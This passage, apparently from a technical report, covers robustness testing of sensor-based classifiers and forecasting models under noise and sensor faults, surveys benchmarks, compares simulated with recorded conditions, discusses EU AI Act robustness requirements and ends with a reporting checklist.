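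The log records total noise, whereas the levels in a sweep include only the added noise. If the test recordings already contain 3 µV of noise, adding 4 µV corresponds to a logged level of 5 µV, because the variances add.

The margin is the distance from the top of the operating range to the level at which performance becomes unacceptable. Suppose that the two-Gaussian detector, with its threshold fixed at 2, needs an F1 of at least 0.50. Its F1 falls to 0.50 at s = 0.9. If the noise exceeds s = 0.45 only 1% of the time, the margin is

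20 log₁₀(0.9 / 0.45) = 6 dB

and the noise could double before F1 became unacceptable. Anyone who plans to retrain the detector needs to allow for the training seed as well. If the limit varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 dB, about one retrained model in 15 would have no margin at all.

### One F1 for varying noise

Now suppose that noise is absent 90% of the time and has s = 2 for the other 10%. Among 10,000 cases, the detector gives these results (each number is rounded separately):

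| | Quiet 90% | Noisy 10% | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive cases | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| True positives | 379 | 34 | 412 |
| False positives | 195 | 176 | 371 |
| F1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The pooled counts give an F1 of 0.64. An average of the two F1 values weighted by time gives 0.69, which is too high because it ignores how many alarms each period produces. The noisy tenth of the time produces almost half of the false alarms. AUC over all cases is still 0.96, compared with 0.98 without noise.

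The pooled F1 meets the requirement of 0.50, although the noise exceeds the limit by 7 dB for one hour in ten. An operator who sees only the pooled figure would not know that F1 drops to 0.26 during that hour.

The calculation also assumes that noise and events are unrelated. They may be related in epilepsy monitoring, since a convulsion shakes the electrodes. If half of the positive cases fell in the noisy tenth, the pooled F1 would be 0.62, almost the same as before, but the detector would miss about 120 events instead of 88.

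### Bursts

When noise varies, looking up its average power on the curve can give the wrong F1. In the example, the average power corresponds to a constant s of 0.63, where the curve gives an F1 of 0.60, but the true F1 is 0.64. Bursts therefore do slightly less harm to this detector than steady noise of the same average power.

Bursts of noise can harm a classifier that fails abruptly more than steady noise of the same average power. Model B, the earlier example of abrupt failure, scores 0.93 at a steady 5 dB. Noise at −5 dB for a tenth of the time has the same average power. If the score is an accuracy, Model B would then average 0.905, with 0.50 during the bursts and 0.95 the rest of the time. A tester therefore needs to know the distribution of noise levels, not just their average.

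The log can miss bursts if it averages over long windows. A half-second burst with 100 times the usual noise power raises the ten-second average only about sixfold. *A Paralleled Multi-Task Learning-Based Framework for Single-Lead ECG Fine-Grained Noise Localization* avoids this in recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECG) by rating the noise at every sample. The paper argues that the usual windows of 1 to 10 seconds dilute short artefacts.

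### Several noisy sensors at once

Extra sensors help only if the features a classifier takes from them survive the fault. In *The Impact of Sensor Faults on Condition Monitoring of a Hydraulic Actuator*, Adams, DeCollo and colleagues (2025) studied a hydraulic system with 17 sensors. They did the reverse of a noise sweep, corrupting the training data and testing on clean data. Some classifiers used the mean of each sensor's signal, and others used its variance.

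A fault in a single sensor made little difference. When they added noise to more and more sensors, starting with the least important, the classifiers that used means kept their accuracy until more than ten sensors were noisy. Those that used variances got worse almost at once. With a constant offset instead of noise, the variances were safe and the means failed. The formulas explain why:

| Fault | Mean becomes | Variance becomes |
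|---|---|---|
| Noise with standard deviation τ | μ | σ² + τ² |
| Constant offset b | μ + b | σ² |

Tolerance of noise also doesn't guarantee tolerance of lost channels. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained EEG models on eight datasets. Under white noise at −5 dB, BrainOmni lost only 6.3 percentage points, while the others lost 11.9 to 20.1. But BrainOmni lost the most when channels dropped out. The effect of noise also depended on which electrodes it affected. Noise at 5 dB lowered performance by only 1.7 points when it affected electrodes away from the brain region most relevant to the task.

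Testing a classifier with one failed sensor is a poor guide to how it will perform when several fail together. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) describes an activity classifier that averages the outputs of separate networks, one for each wearable device. Losing any one device lowers F1 by less than 0.9 points, but the weights in the average are fixed and equal, so they cannot adapt when several devices fail.

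### SensorFault-Bench

Before asking whether simulated faults resemble real ones, it is worth asking whether robustness to one simulated fault carries over to another. SensorFault-Bench, by Windmann and colleagues, tests this for forecasting models, which predict future readings instead of choosing a class. Its four datasets cover air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and freeway traffic. Each model receives 96 hours of readings with one of eight faults:

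| Fault | Strongest setting |
|---|---|
| Drift | constant offset of 0.75 standard deviations |
| Attenuation | signal shrinks to a quarter of its size |
| Noise | Gaussian noise of one standard deviation |
| Spike | one error of 7.5 standard deviations per channel |
| Time stretch | part of the signal runs five times too slowly |
| Time compression | part of the signal runs ten times too fast |
| Stuck sensor | last valid reading repeats for the whole window |
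| Missing data | half of the window is missing on every channel |

All faults except missing data affect up to half of the eligible channels. Windmann and colleagues draw the severity at random between zero and the strongest setting. For each model, they report the squared error on clean data, the error under the fault that harms it most, and the ratio of the second to the first.

An inaccurate model can still have a low ratio. On the traffic data, a naive forecast that repeats the previous day's readings had a ratio of only 1.21, but its clean error was 1.27, compared with 0.45 for PatchTST, the best model on clean data. Models can also become more accurate under faults without becoming less sensitive to them. Adversarial training lowered the error under faults on the traffic data but raised the ratio.

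Clean error was again an unreliable predictor of error under faults. On the wind turbine data without faults, two models had slightly lower error than GRU, a recurrent network, but GRU had the lowest error under faults and the lowest ratio.

To test transfer, Windmann and colleagues trained models on seven other kinds of fault. This consistently lowered the ratio on the traffic data, but on the air quality and wind turbine data it helped or hurt depending on the training seed. No method improved robustness on every dataset. RevIN, a popular method that rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation, increased the average error under the worst fault on every dataset with every seed. Rescaling also made SeizureTransformer vulnerable to contact noise, but Windmann and colleagues did not test whether the cause was the same.

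Even a change of task can change which fault is worst. When models predicted all seven channels of the transformer data 96 hours ahead, stuck or missing readings usually did the most harm. When they predicted only the oil temperature, faults in the values themselves were worst for all seven models. An operator therefore can't assume that a sweep from another task applies, even if the sensors are the same.

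### Can testers predict the damage without a test?

Testers would not need noise sweeps if they could predict a fault's effect from a dataset's properties. Benedick, Robert and Le Traon (2021), in *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings*, tried to make such predictions with seven algorithms and 20 sensor datasets. They studied transmission faults rather than noise. Some samples swapped places, and others went missing and were replaced by interpolation. They trained each algorithm five times on each dataset, kept the best of the five models, and then discarded those with an accuracy of 90% or less, which left 53 models.

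ResNet lost about 30 points of accuracy on average when a fifth of the samples were swapped with others up to ten places away, while a simple multilayer perceptron lost only about 3. Missing samples usually did little harm because interpolation restored most of the signal.

Benedick and colleagues then trained decision trees to predict whether a fault would lower a model's accuracy by more than one point. The trees used the fault's settings and five properties of the dataset, such as its length and how strongly signals of the same class correlate. The final test used new data from a light sensor for sorting coloured parts in a model factory.

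For swapped samples, the predictions were right 89% of the time for WEASEL, an algorithm that counts recurring patterns, but only 12% to 43% of the time for the five neural networks, which is worse than a coin toss. The order of robustness had changed. On the factory data, the multilayer perceptron lost up to about 12 points, while ResNet lost only about one. The trees were trained on twelve datasets and tested on one, which is too few to rule out prediction in general. But the result is a clear reason not to choose a model based on its robustness on someone else's data.

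### Simulated and recorded conditions

Driving research has some of the most direct comparisons between simulated and real degradation. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested models that assign a class to every pixel of a street photograph. They scored each model on simulated corruptions of medium severity and on photographs taken in real bad weather or at night, then calculated the correlation between the two scores across models:

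| Simulated | Recorded | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | Average of all conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that simulated corruptions are a reliable substitute for comparing models, though not for every condition. The average correlation supports this only in part, because generally better models tend to score higher on both sets, which would produce some correlation even if the simulation were unrealistic. The individual results are more useful for assessing a particular risk. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so a simulation's name is a poor guide to what it predicts.

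Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026), in *Failure or Drift?*, made a similar comparison for programs that track a camera's path from its video. With simple image filters, DPVO did better than DROID-SLAM in 30 of 43 settings. With more realistic simulations, which account for the depth of the scene, DROID-SLAM did better in all 33. DROID-SLAM also had a lower average error on recorded drives in rain and in winter, by 16 and 5 metres. On an evening drive, however, DPVO was better by 11 metres, although DROID-SLAM had done better in the simulation.

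The simulation picked the better tracker in two of three real conditions. This is weak evidence, because random guessing would do at least as well half the time, and there was only one drive per condition, each on a different route. A higher severity setting in the simulation did not always make tracking harder. DROID-SLAM's error fell from 112 metres in the mildest simulated rain to 88 metres in the strongest.

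Real bad weather can appear to improve detection. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) tested five car detectors on two sets of lidar recordings, in which a laser measures the distance to surrounding objects. Detection got better as snowfall increased, whereas earlier simulations typically showed it getting steadily worse.

Falling snow still hurt detection. When Yang and Bos filtered it out of the set with heavier snowfall, the detection score rose by an average of 6.7%, but the upward trend remained. Each car returned more laser points in heavier snow, with a correlation of 0.82 in one set and 0.73 in the other. Yang and Bos suggest that snow on a car makes it larger and scatters light back to the sensor, whereas smooth paint reflects much of the light away. The simulations had included only the snow in the air.

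The recorded scenes with heavy snow also differed from the others in ways that nobody controlled, so recorded data isn't a better test in every respect. A tester needs simulations to explain a failure and field recordings to estimate how often it will happen.

### Recorded noise added to clean signals

A compromise is to record real noise and add it to clean signals with known labels. In *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG*, Ashhad, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) used a public database with half-hour recordings of three kinds of ECG noise: slow baseline movement, muscle activity and electrode motion. They added random excerpts to the test heartbeats at SNRs from 15 to 0 dB, and ran a separate test with white noise. Their method of combining two networks beat the alternatives under white noise and all three recorded kinds. Testing with white noise alone would have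 led to the same choice of method here, but the alternatives were variants of a single design.

Testers can also extract artefacts from recordings that experts have cleaned. *Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification* (2026) subtracts the clean version of a skin-conductance signal from the raw one to isolate the artefact. It then adds these artefacts to other recordings, regardless of label, disturbing between 4% and 17% of the samples. As the title indicates, a cleaner waveform did not make the classifier more accurate, so testers should judge a noise filter by the classifier's score.

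Some sensing conditions, such as walking, are easy enough to record directly. *MAJIC* (2026) describes a wearable that recognises emotion in speech partly from jaw movement. Its developers trained the model on people who were still, fine-tuned it with some of each wearer's data, and then tested it on people who were walking, where its F1 was 88%. Because of the fine-tuning, this result doesn't show how a frozen model would perform.

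Tests of machine-vibration classifiers would also benefit from recorded background noise. *A Time-Frequency Dual-Domain Multi-Scale Convolutional Neural Network for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* (2026) cites strong background noise in factories as its motivation, but tests its classifier with white noise at seven SNRs. Neighbouring machines produce vibration with peaks at particular frequencies, which could overlap with the signs of a worn bearing. An engineer could record that vibration while the monitored machine is off and add it to the test signals.

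### Monitoring noise and abstaining

If the system measures its own input noise, it can respond when the noise passes the limit. In the two-Gaussian example, it has three options for the noisy tenth:

| Response to noise | True positives | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the threshold at 2 | 412 | 371 | 0.64 |
| Raise the threshold to 3.7 | 397 | 241 | 0.70 |
| Give no answer | 379 | 195 | 0.71 |

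The last row counts all 50 positive cases in the noisy tenth as missed. Abstaining still gives the highest F1 because it avoids 176 false alarms while losing 34 detections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is, which F1 does not measure. Leaving the noisy cases out of the score would raise F1 to 0.74 and hide the lost detections, so a report should always state how often the system abstains.

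Abstaining also makes a failure visible. In the camera-tracking study by Thomas and colleagues, an older program, ORB-SLAM2, returned no usable path in 39 of 101 simulated runs. The two newer trackers returned a path every time, but under the more realistic simulations that path was often wrong by more than 100 metres. A vehicle can switch to another sensor when tracking stops, but it may follow a wrong path without warning.

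A noise monitor can reject a signal because it is unusual rather than noisy. *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment* (2026) tests a network that classifies whether an ECG is good enough to use. The network accepted 98% of the signal from people with a normal rhythm and 2% of pure noise, but only 77% of the signal from a set of arrhythmia recordings. In another database, it accepted just 740 of 1,445 recordings with rare abnormal rhythms. Some of the rejected recordings may have been noisy, but an arrhythmia detector that relied on this monitor could still miss many of the patients who need it most. Testers should therefore measure the monitor's rejection rate separately for positive and negative cases.

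### Legal requirements and standards

The European Union's AI Act will require AI systems it classes as high-risk to be robust to faults. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. In the instructions for use, providers must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it.

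The article sets no noise level, minimum score or test procedure. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the article's requirements and the other duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission has requested standards on robustness, among other subjects, from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC (*General FAQ*). A provider that follows a harmonised standard can gain a presumption of conformity with the Act. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed on measures to have key standards ready by the end of 2026. However, the robustness standard is at an early stage. DIN, the German standards body, dates the start of its project on the standard to 4 August 2026 (*AI trustworthiness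 framework*).

StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the separate draft standard for accuracy as not specific to any sector. If the robustness standard is equally general, it is unlikely to specify how much noise a seizure detector should tolerate. At the international level, ISO/IEC (2025) has circulated a draft on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends an existing specification, ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022, for choosing classification metrics. For now, providers have to choose a noise range themselves and justify it with measurements.

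### Reporting checklist

A report on a noise sweep should include:

- the model version, preprocessing and fixed threshold, and how the developers chose the threshold
- the kind of noise, where the tester added it, how its strength was calculated, and whether channels shared it
- any noise or missing channels in the training data
- every noise level, with the number of training seeds, noise draws and test cases
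- recall, false positive rate, AUC, and F1 at the fixed and re-chosen thresholds for each level, with the share of positive cases
- paired confidence intervals for the change from the clean score
- the floor, half-loss level and transition width of each model's curve
- the share of time at each noise level in use, and how long the operator measured it
- the lowest acceptable score, the margin in decibels and the pooled F1
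- results with recorded noise, or a statement that there are none
- what the system does when noise exceeds the limit, how often that happens and how many events it misses as a result
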